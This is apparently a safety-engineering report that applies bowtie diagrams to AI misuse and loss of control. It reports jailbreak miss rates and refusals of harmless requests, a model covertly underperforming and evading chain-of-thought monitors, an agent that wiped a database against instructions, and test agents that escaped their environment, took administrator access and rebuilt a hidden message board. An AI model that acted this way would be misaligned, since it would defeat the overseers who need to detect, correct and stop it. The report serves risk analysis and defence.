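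| Test | Harmful requests missed, GPT-5.6 Sol | Harmful requests missed, Astra | Harmless requests refused, GPT-5.6 Sol | Harmless requests refused, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests | 5.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak set, severe biology | 89.7% | 1.8% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| SecureBio test with safeguards | 33.8% | 17.1% | 1.0% | 4.7% |

Astra missed fewer harmful requests in every test but refused more harmless ones. In SecureBio's test, the share of harmless requests refused rose from about 1% to almost 5%, which matters to a biologist who uses the model every day.

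SecureBio's failure rate for Astra is much higher than OpenAI's, even though SecureBio's test included more safeguards. The two organisations probably drew the line between acceptable and harmful requests in different places. When it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also noted that answers counted as failures can vary considerably in risk. The 17.1% is therefore not the share of requests that produced dangerous help.

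### Why a failure rate does not carry over

Engineers measure a barrier's reliability by its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. Tests can give a useful PFD for a shutdown valve if they resemble real demands, because gas leaks do not adapt to the valve's weaknesses. A PFD is harder to estimate for an AI model's refusals, because a person who wants a forbidden answer can keep trying and learn from each refusal.

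In the fixed jailbreak set, Astra missed 2.7% of attacks in a second biology category, "high risk". If every attempt had this chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts would succeed is:

1 − (1 − 0.027)ⁿ

This gives 24% for ten attempts and about 94% for 100. The real figure could be lower, since a model that refuses one request will probably refuse others like it. It could also be higher, because a user can learn which requests come closest to working. The fixed test cannot show which effect is stronger.

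OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models, including against attackers not used in training. A failure rate from this test should be reported with the number of attempts and the type of attacker, because a more skilled or patient attacker could get a different result.

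Measured miss rates also depend on the choice of prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 5.7% of severe biology requests in one test and 89.7% in the other. The second figure is so high partly because the prompts came from attackers instructed to defeat earlier models. Neither figure is Sol's failure rate in ordinary use. Astra may have had an advantage in the jailbreak test, since OpenAI had trained it against similar attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

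A new model needs new measurements even if its training is similar. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released after Astra, but Sol missed 18.7% of the severe biology attacks, compared with Astra's 1.8%. Activation classifiers need new measurements too, because activation patterns differ between models and OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one.

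### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitorability is the extent to which a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehaviour. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

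To measure this control, OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar increase in its own test, from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93% for Astra. The same ability could help a model keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

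OpenAI also told models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also saw the rest of the record, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model covertly underperforming. That limitation would also weaken any blocking evaluation that relies on the model performing as well as it can.

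Monitors did better when harmful actions were visible. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy service, a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. In a separate sabotage test, a specialised monitor with the full record missed very little, although Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages OpenAI's security team. Without that alert, staff may not learn of the problem in time to stop the work, which is a serious failure for a barrier that relies on them to do so.

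OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It also found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But monitorability also fell in tests without instructions to evade. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while those that saw the full record generally did worse.

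Looped Transformers run information through the same parts of a model repeatedly. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people could not read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

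The decline varies among newer models. In results added to the system card on 22 September, GPT-6 Sol followed the rules for its reasoning in 23.2% of cases, a rate much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's than to Astra's. It also showed no sign of evading the monitor in the decoy test.

### A performance standard for stopping an AI agent

OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. A performance standard would define such a limit as a number and specify what must happen when a model falls short of it.

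The sketch below describes a barrier for a coding agent inside a developer's network. The barrier's function is to stop the agent before it completes an unauthorised data transfer or disables a security control. The barrier includes a monitor, software that suspends the agent, and an engineer who decides whether work can resume. The headings are those of the Norwegian offshore regulator, and the figures are invented for illustration.

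| Heading | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The monitor covers every session in which the agent can use tools | Compare session records with monitoring records each week |
| Functionality | The barrier stops at least 95% of planted severe violations before completion | Plant violations in realistic tasks |
| Functionality | The agent stops within five seconds of a severe alert | Trigger alerts without warning and time the response |
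| Functionality | The barrier wrongly interrupts no more than 0.1% of ordinary tasks | Review a sample of interruptions and uninterrupted tasks |
| Integrity | The agent stops if the monitor fails or someone switches it off | Disconnect the monitor each month |
| Robustness | The barrier meets the 95% requirement when the agent has instructions to avoid detection | Independent adaptive test before each change of model, monitor or tools |

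Like the guards' two-minute limit, the five-second limit must fit the threat. The team should first time the agent's fastest harmful action, then set the limit below that time.

To show with 95% confidence that the barrier stops at least 95% of planted violations, the team would need 59 independent trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that it stops at least 99% would take 299. Either result would apply only to the kinds of violation the team planted and the conditions it tested.

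The limit on false interruptions is stricter than it looks. OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour. A false interruption rate of 0.1% would add about 54 needless stops over the same tasks. Engineers who kept losing work this way might ignore alerts or ask for exemptions, so the standard should require every exemption to have an owner and an expiry date.

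One named manager would own the whole barrier, including the parts run by other departments. If a new model failed the detection test, the manager would have to withhold its tools or keep the previous model in use until the barrier passed again.

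## What does a bowtie for AI misuse look like?

Two longer surveys include short examples of bowties for AI misuse, described only in words. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and suggested how AI companies could use them. In their example, users get round the rate limits on a model's programming interface, which cap how many requests each customer can send in a given time. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards. In their example, a model provides information on making bioweapons.

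| | Koessler and Schuett | Gipiškis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | None named | A model that can generate harmful outputs |
| Top event | Users bypass the rate limits | The model provides information on how to create dangerous bioweapons |
| Causes | Users open several accounts; users steal other people's access keys; users run one key on several devices at once | Dangerous training data; a lack of fine-tuning before deployment |
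| Preventive side | Authentication; rate limits tied to internet addresses; a cap on devices per key | Filtering of training data; rigorous red teaming |
| Consequences | Users train other models on a large number of outputs | Someone creates and uses a bioweapon with the information |
| Reactive side | Automated alerts for unusual use; human review of use cases; account suspension | Know-your-customer policies; censoring of outputs |
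| Escalation factors | None | None |
| Barrier owners | None | None |

### Bypassing a rate limit

The rate-limit example is the more complete of the two because its causes are things a user might actually do, and each has a plausible control. For example, authentication makes a stolen key harder to use, and a limit tied to an internet address can catch someone who runs several accounts from one place.

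One of the causes, using one key on several devices, may not be a threat. It bypasses the limit only if the provider counts requests per device. If the provider counts them per key, the devices share one allowance and the user gains nothing. A team drawing the full diagram would have to find out how the provider counts requests.

The three reactive controls on the right side of the bowtie look like a single barrier under the oil and gas rules, because the alert detects unusual use, a reviewer decides whether it is abuse, and the suspension stops it. Suspension cannot recover outputs the user has already collected, so the barrier works only if it acts before the user has enough of them to train another model.

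Koessler and Schuett mention escalation factors as part of "more sophisticated versions" of the method but include none in their AI examples. One would be easy to add here. Thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and a provider that kept blocking them might relax the address limit for everyone there, including a user with 20 accounts.

### Customer checks on the wrong side

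Neither cause in the bioweapons sketch meets the definition of a threat. Dangerous training data does not make a model produce instructions until someone asks for them, and a lack of fine-tuning is a missing safeguard. The sketch leaves out the person who asks, and it lists red teaming as a barrier, although red teaming is a test.

The placement of customer checks and output censoring is stranger. Gipiškis and colleagues put both on the reactive, or mitigating, side, but their top event is the model *providing* the information. Both belong on the left, because censoring stops the answer before it reaches the user and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, know-your-customer checks take place before the developer grants access to certain capabilities.

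The original placement would be partly right if the top event were the model *generating* dangerous text inside the developer's system, because an output filter would then act after the top event and count as mitigation. Customer checks would still come before it, so they would not. The records from those checks could help investigators trace a user later, but that is a different barrier, which requires someone to act on the records.

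This is probably because the sketch sorts measures by when the developer applies them. Data filtering and red teaming happen before deployment, while customer checks and censoring happen during it. That is a reasonable way to organise a catalogue, but in a bowtie it hides the fact that the diagram has no barriers between a dangerous answer and a biological attack. Moving customer checks and censoring to the left, where they belong, leaves the right side empty.

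### A fuller bowtie for biological misuse

There are many obstacles between a model's answer and an attack. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, and release it.

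The bowtie below is an illustration. Its hazard is a highly capable AI model that also has legitimate uses in biology, and its top event is the model giving a malicious person substantial help towards a biological attack. Its two consequences are an epidemic and an attack that harms only the people directly exposed. Most of the barrier types come from RAND and the Frontier Model Forum, but the arrangement, owners and most of the escalation factors are new to this report. The last column applies if the developer publishes the model's weights.

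| Side | Barrier type | Path | Possible owner | Escalation factor | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Refusal training | Ordinary user asks for help | Head of model training | New jailbreak | Users can remove it |
| Preventive | Classifiers that block answers | Ordinary user asks for help | Head of safeguards | Harmful request resembles normal research | Gone |
| Preventive | Identity check | Impostor applies for trusted access | Trusted access manager | Stolen documents | Gone |
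| Preventive | Login protection | Outsider takes over an approved account | Head of account security | User shares login details | Gone |
| Preventive | Account review with power to suspend | Approved user turns malicious; outsider takes over an approved account | Head of misuse investigations | Backlog of cases | Gone |
| Preventive | Protection of weights | Thief copies the model | Head of information security | Employee with unnecessary access | No longer relevant |
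| Mitigating | Report to police, who intervene | Both consequences | Police, with a contact at the developer | False name on the account | Gone |
| Mitigating | Screening of DNA and RNA orders | Both consequences | Synthesis company | Supplier that does not screen | Remains |
| Mitigating | Customer checks by other suppliers | Both consequences | Supplier | Shell company | Remains |
| Mitigating | Checks by automated laboratories | Both consequences | Laboratory operator | Laboratory without oversight | Remains |
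| Mitigating | Outbreak detection and public health response | Epidemic | Public health agency | Late detection | Remains |

The threats are routes to the model rather than types of people, because each route meets different barriers. The type of person still affects how well a barrier works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes non-experts from experts, including those working for states, and considers AI agents that do parts of the work with little human involvement. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only individuals and very small groups trying to cause an epidemic, and says that misuse by states needs a separate analysis. A developer could use the same diagram for a lone novice and a state laboratory, but would need separate evidence that each barrier is effective against each.

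Trusted access has its own lines because it is now common. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users for access to advanced capabilities and monitor account activity.

On the right side of the bowtie, a report to the police is only a detector unless the police act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic found that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned the accounts, which was its own barrier, and also reported them, though the value of the report depended on its recipient.

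Screening DNA and RNA orders is probably the most important barrier outside the developer, since it can stop a design on a computer from becoming physical material. It works only if the company receiving the order does it. The Frontier Model Forum noted in July 2025 that the law did not require screening and some companies did not do it. An open letter in June 2026 still called for mandatory screening.

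The diagram omits export controls because they cover only goods and technology that cross a border, and would need a separate line. It also omits safeguards built into individual biological design tools because AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, as the Frontier Model Forum reports from recent experiments.

Almost all the barriers on the right side of the bowtie belong to organisations that the AI developer does not control. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a category for such measures, "societal readiness", which aims to keep severe attacks difficult even for people who have help from AI. A developer can support this work by sharing information about threats, but it cannot order a test of a synthesis company's screening. Until the owners of these barriers supply information about them, the developer should mark them white, which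 means "no current information" in the colour scheme that CCPS and the Energy Institute suggest. Otherwise, the diagram could make a release look safer because of barriers that nobody at the company has checked.

### Where to put the top event

"Substantial help" needs a written threshold, or nobody can say whether the top event has happened. The evidence on how much current models help is mixed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a trial in which 153 people with little experience in biology attempted laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four participants with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five who could use only the internet. But on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI models scored 28%, while leading experts, who took only portions of it, averaged 22%.

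A threshold based on written answers could therefore record a top event even when the user would have failed in the lab. The trial was published in February 2026, so it provides little evidence about newer models. A cautious developer might still prefer this stricter threshold and accept some false alarms.

An analyst can also place the top event later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses flowcharts rather than bowties, but it names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk. For biological and similar weapons, the event is the release of the agent and the consequence is mass injury and death. In the 2024 catalogue, to which Chin also contributed, the event was a model's answer.

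If release were at the centre, the screening of DNA orders would move to the left, leaving mainly the response to the outbreak on the right. That would suit a public health agency. The earlier event suits an AI developer better, because the left side then contains the barriers the developer owns and can test. Similarly, Chin's model for cyber misuse puts the attack itself at the centre. Measures to limit an AI model's abilities and strengthen its targets' defences come before the attack, and measures to limit the damage come after it.

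### What open weights remove

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. The UK's AI Security Institute says that once the weights are public, most safeguards that depend on the developer's systems, access control or continuing maintenance are "largely infeasible". Safeguards built into the model are still there after the download, but users may be able to remove them. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was, in her words, "pretty trivial and low-cost".

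A developer can publish classifiers along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can easily switch the classifiers off. It also reports that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that terms of use have little practical force. A developer that cannot see how people use the model also has nothing to report to the police.

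The left side of the diagram is then almost empty. The remaining barrier is a one-time evaluation before release, which can lead the developer to withhold the weights. To be useful, it has to test the model as an attacker would modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss for harmful uses before releasing it. This improved its performance, especially in biology, but on average the modified model stayed below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights were not public. OpenAI concluded that the release might add some biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could already do.

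The comparison with existing models weakens this reasoning, because it allows each new open model to be as dangerous as the best closed one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b, the model OpenAI released, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on one set of biology questions. A mistake would also be permanent, because a developer can patch a closed model or take it offline but cannot recall a file that people have copied.

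Filtering the training data is the main technical measure that can remain effective after release. The table omits it because it is part of the design rather than a barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering protects open-weight models more robustly, but describes the available techniques as immature overall. The Frontier Model Forum warns that further training may restore some of what the filter removed.

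The barriers outside the developer remain, and they now have to provide nearly all the protection. A team could make the diagram more useful for an open-weight model by moving the top event to the right, for example to "an attacker obtains the materials for a biological agent". Screening and supplier checks would then be preventive barriers, and the people who run them would need to help draw the diagram.

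Open release of one company's model can also weaken the barriers in another company's bowtie. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. The closed model's developer then faces an escalation factor that someone else controls.

None of this settles whether a developer should release the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the largest models take so much expertise to run and modify that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Open models also help defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on closed models had blocked their work. A bowtie for misuse shows the barriers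 that a release removes but has no place to show how the release helps defenders.

### Threats that someone chooses

The threats on the left of a misuse bowtie influence one another, because an attacker may respond to a stronger barrier on one path by trying another. By contrast, improving a depot's rules for deliveries does not make its level gauge stick more often.

Suppose there are four routes to a model's help. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time on three of them and 20% of the time on the fourth. If attempts were spread evenly, the average chance of success would be:

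(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.20) / 4 = 5.75%

An attacker who knows the weak route will succeed 20% of the time. If the developer makes the three strong routes ten times stronger, the average success rate across the four routes falls to about 5.1%, but the informed attacker's stays at 20%. Reducing the weak route's success rate to 1% instead would bring both figures to 1%. These numbers are invented, and real attackers rarely know every route, but the example shows why the weakest route deserves more attention than the average.

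The weakest path may also lead to another company's model. University of Cambridge research reported by the Irish Times found that Boko Haram militants had used AI tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices. A bowtie for only one of these models would show an attacker's path ending at a refusal, even though the attacker might have asked another model. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly note, in discussing release decisions, that if one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that instead.

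Barriers can also change how attackers behave. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outright refusals may encourage malicious users to vary their methods, which makes misuse harder to detect. A developer might therefore let a suspicious conversation continue under close monitoring, although this risks giving the user useful help. In bowtie terms, refusal may be an escalation factor for account review. Other barriers work partly by deterring attackers. RAND includes the ability to trace an attack to its source among its layers of defence, because attackers who expect to be caught may not begin. Tracing sits on the far right of the diagram, but it deters attackers before any threat on the left arises, and a bowtie has no line to connect the two.

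The threats need frequent revision for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends describing the attacker, the steps of the attack and the points where AI would help most, then updating this account as attackers try new techniques. A bowtie can record the results, but it does not generate new attacks for the team to consider, and an attacker may use a route that nobody in the workshop thought of. Some attackers may also find a single method that gets past several barriers at once.

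### Who should see the diagram

A complete misuse bowtie would be useful to an attacker. Koessler and Schuett warn that some of these diagrams "need to be very well protected" because malicious people could exploit them. The barrier names are usually not sensitive, since developers already publish them. The escalation factors are more sensitive because they describe how each barrier fails. A current record of which barriers are out of service would be even more sensitive, because an attacker could use it to decide when to try.

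This conflicts with one of the method's main attractions, which Koessler and Schuett also mention: a bowtie is easy to show to managers and auditors. An oil company can display its diagram in the control room because reading it does not make the tank more likely to overflow. An AI developer would probably need a public version with the threats, barrier types and owners, and a restricted one with the escalation factors, detailed test results and current condition of each barrier. Outsiders could not tell from the public version whether the barriers work, so an independent auditor would need access to the restricted one.

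## What does a bowtie for loss of control look like?

In a bowtie for loss of control, the danger comes from an AI agent that acts without authorisation and that people may be unable to stop. Everyone involved may mean well, whereas a bowtie for misuse has a person on the left who wants something harmful from a model. The published examples put different events in the middle of the diagram, and this choice largely determines how much protection the right side can offer.

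### Three published versions

Koessler and Schuett cite an early bowtie, from 2022, whose author borrowed the method from oil and gas safety. It covers the deployment of a harmful AI system. Their own example covers a model that copies itself during or just after training. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a paper written for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, includes a third in a table that compares risk analysis techniques. None of the three contains probabilities, although a bowtie from 2026 does.

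| | 2022 version | Koessler and Schuett | Touzet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Misalignment: the model has learned a goal that people did not intend | None named | None named |
| Top event | A harmful AI system is deployed | The model copies itself | A human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent |
| Threats | The model pursues its goal too hard; it has influence over the world | The model has access to training software or extra hardware; it persuades people to give it access | New capabilities emerge; the model rapidly improves itself; it only appears to share its developers' goals |
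| Preventive side | Limits on how hard the model pursues a goal; limits on computing power; little contact with the outside world; a decision not to deploy | Separation from other networks; access only with several people's approval | Red teaming; limited computing resources; interpretability tools |
| Consequences | Catastrophe | Copies evade the off switch; nobody knows whether all copies have been found; nobody notices | The AI pursues its own goals; it acquires resources; global catastrophe |
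| Mitigating side | AI systems identify themselves as AI; an off switch; a model that accepts correction | Physical access controls; automatic detection of copies; incident response plans | International shutdown protocols; human oversight; planned incident response |

Only the 2022 version explains how its barriers might fail. For example, it notes that people may let a confined model out, and that a test for power-seeking behaviour is not really a barrier because it only identifies the behaviour.

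The diagram's threats are a bigger problem, because neither could cause the top event alone. According to the reasoning behind the diagram, a catastrophe needs a misaligned goal, a strong push towards it and influence over the world, all together. A model that has no influence or pursues nothing could not cause one. These causes belong under an AND gate, which a bowtie cannot include. A reader who takes the two threats as separate routes will conclude that both need blocking, when blocking either would be enough.

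Misalignment is also an odd choice of hazard, because a depot's operator wants to keep the gasoline but no developer wants to keep a misaligned goal. The hazard would instead be the highly capable agent, and misalignment would help explain why it might act against instructions.

Touzet and colleagues also list conditions as threats, such as a model gaining a new capability, which can happen without the model using it against anyone. Their consequences overlap with their threats, since a model that only appears to share its developers' goals is presumably pursuing its own before anyone loses control. Of their three preventive barriers, red teaming is a test and interpretability tools can at most detect a problem. Only the limit on computing resources could restrain the agent, and no one could judge whether it was strong enough without a specific figure.

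In Koessler and Schuett's example, nobody noticing the copy means that the automatic detector has failed, so it belongs on a side branch as the result of an escalation factor rather than among the harms. They also put access controls on both sides of the diagram. This can work only if the two entries refer to different boundaries, such as one around the training computers and another around the company's network, because a model that has already crossed a boundary has shown that it does not hold.

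Koessler and Schuett's example is a paragraph long, Touzet and colleagues' is a table row, and both only illustrate a technique. The 2022 version is much longer and proposes a way for model developers to think about safety. A team at an AI company that used any of the three as a template would repeat its mistakes.

### Human oversight after humans have lost control

The clearest category error is in Touzet and colleagues' bowtie, which places "human-in-the-loop oversight" on the right as a mitigating barrier. Such oversight usually means that a person must approve an agent's actions or can overrule them. If the person can still refuse an action and the agent complies, humans have not lost effective control, so the top event has not happened. If the agent no longer complies, the barrier no longer exists. Oversight therefore belongs on the left, with the barriers that prevent the top event.

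One defense of the original placement is that different people are involved. An operator might lose control of an agent while bank staff still had to approve any transfer the agent requested. Their approval would then be a real mitigating barrier, but the diagram would have to show that it depends on the bank's staff and what they can refuse.

The international shutdown protocol needs the same clarification. An agent might ignore its operator's command to stop while the company that runs the data centre can still cut the power. But if loss of control means that nobody can shut the agent down, a shutdown protocol cannot work after control is lost.

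Among the mitigating measures in the 2022 version, the model's acceptance of correction is the least independent, because developers would have to train it into the model, and the training that produced a harmful goal may also have failed to produce this acceptance. A physical off switch does not need the model's cooperation, although a capable model might try to keep people from using it. The 2022 version also suggests automatic limits that stop a system after a certain running time or amount of computing, which take effect without anyone having to notice a problem first.

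### How much control has to be lost?

Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two definitions from broad consultations. The one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The one in the *International AI Safety Report* covers only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

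Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the European definition, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. It would not count under the other definition, because people regained control easily.

If the top event is based on the *International AI Safety Report*, the right side of the bowtie is almost empty, because any barrier that could restore control would be a path to regaining it, which the report's definition rules out. The European definition allows such barriers.

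Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by distinguishing three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containment is still possible. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The degree depends on the harm's severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt).

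*The Loss of Control Playbook* puts the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This figure is a 2011 American risk assessment's threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. The paper's review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, all well above the boundary. The literature has given little concrete attention to the small incidents that a developer is most likely to meet first.

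The figures are less useful for judging persistence, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both measures. A disaster that is expensive but ends quickly therefore gets the same persistence score as an equally expensive one that nobody can stop, even though the second would leave far fewer mitigating barriers.

The three degrees describe how an incident turns out, so they fit the right side of a bowtie better than the middle. An agent that leaves its test environment could cause a deviation if staff stop it that afternoon, or bounded loss of control if it disables part of a power grid before they stop it. The same top event can lead to any of the three degrees, and the mitigating barriers help determine which one occurs.

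| Top event | Barriers mostly on the left | Barriers still available on the right |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment | Isolation; network controls; limits on its tools | Stop the run; revoke credentials; warn other companies |
| A copy runs on computers outside the developer's control | The above, plus protection of weights | Find the copy; have the host shut it down |
| An agent disrupts essential services and resists shutdown | The above, plus tracing and removal of copies | Disconnect the services; cut power; use manual backups |
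| Nobody can regain control | Everything that could stop the agent | Almost nothing |

All four diagrams in the table contain the same barriers, so moving down the table does not make anyone less safe. But only the first diagram prompts a team to plan for the hours after an escape. In the last, the same plan appears as one more way to prevent the end of the world, with no indication that the team will need it as soon as the agent escapes.

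Defining the top event too early also causes problems. If any unauthorised action counts, the event may happen every day, often trivially, and staff may stop taking it seriously. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms could make people sceptical of the whole subject. For a developer, "an agent reaches systems outside its authorised environment" is probably a reasonable compromise, because it is specific enough to test and still leaves time to act. A government might prefer a second bowtie centred on the disruption of essential services, where its own barriers are.

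Stix and colleagues would add malfunction to the list of threats, which the published bowties leave out. They expect that AI systems might sometimes malfunction even if researchers solved misalignment, so an agent could cross a boundary without any goal that conflicts with its developer's. For the left side of the bowtie, they advise limiting an agent's access and permissions to what its task requires, which works the same way whether the agent is misaligned or faulty.

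### Who would detect, decide and act?

A mitigating barrier for loss of control must detect, decide and act, just as a gas shutdown does. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) identifies gaps in detection, escalation and containment, which correspond closely to these three functions.

Detection depends mostly on AI developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Independent evaluators do limited checking. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

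*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a scale of warning levels. Level 0 means normal operation, and level 1 means that warning signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. The levels rise as incidents become more common in deployed systems. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale could help a government follow a trend over several months, but it would be a poor trigger for action during an incident. An agent escaping from a controlled test could look like a level 1 case even though someone should stop it immediately.

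Deciding is the weakest part because there are no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. According to Stix and colleagues, a California law already includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of advanced models should identify, respond to and report. Reporting an incident informs officials but does not give anyone the authority to disconnect a data centre.

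Exercises give some idea of how officials would cope. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that two tabletop exercises at their institute revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of loss of control. RAND runs a series of exercises in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. A committee can weigh an attack on the economy or a foreign government's involvement, but an agent could do a lot of damage before the committee met.

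Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential for acting on a detected threat, but they may not be enough. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may be ineffective if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. The barrier therefore has to act quickly to work, as the guards at the offshore facility did.

National preparations differ. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) finds that the US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions about implementation and legal authority unanswered. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, matches three severity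 classes to specific scenarios so that the response can be proportionate. These are plans and proposals, which are not evidence that the people named in them could carry them out.

The next table divides the right side by where the agent is. The assignments and the assessments in the last column are original analysis.

| Where the agent is | Who detects it | Who decides | Who acts | Does the barrier exist? |
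|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's network | Developer's monitoring | Developer's security staff | Developer stops the agent | Yes, but it may be slow |
| On another company's systems | That company's security team | Both companies | Victim cuts access; developer stops the agent | Partly; it depends on contact between them |
| On computers nobody has identified | Nobody clearly responsible | No agreed authority | Companies that host the computers | Mostly missing |
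| In essential services | Operators of the services | Government | Operators and emergency services | Partly; general emergency plans may help |

Each row involves more parties than the one above, and fewer of them have practised together. Stopping the agent may not be enough. Stix and colleagues distinguish between preventing further actions by an AI system and interrupting the harmful process it has already started. If an agent has published a stolen password, switching it off does not make the password secret again. The right side of the bowtie therefore needs at least two barrier functions, possibly with different owners.

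### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that it switched off certain safeguards for the test so that the results would show the models' full capabilities. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the activity, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

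If the top event is "agents gain unauthorised internet access from a test environment", it happened more than once. The dates below come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

- **26 May:** Agents in training gained internet access they were not supposed to have. Around this time, an internal team noticed the access and an improvised message board that agents had built in a shared software service.
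- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** After agents had overloaded the shared service, responders discovered that they had also gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses.
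- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.
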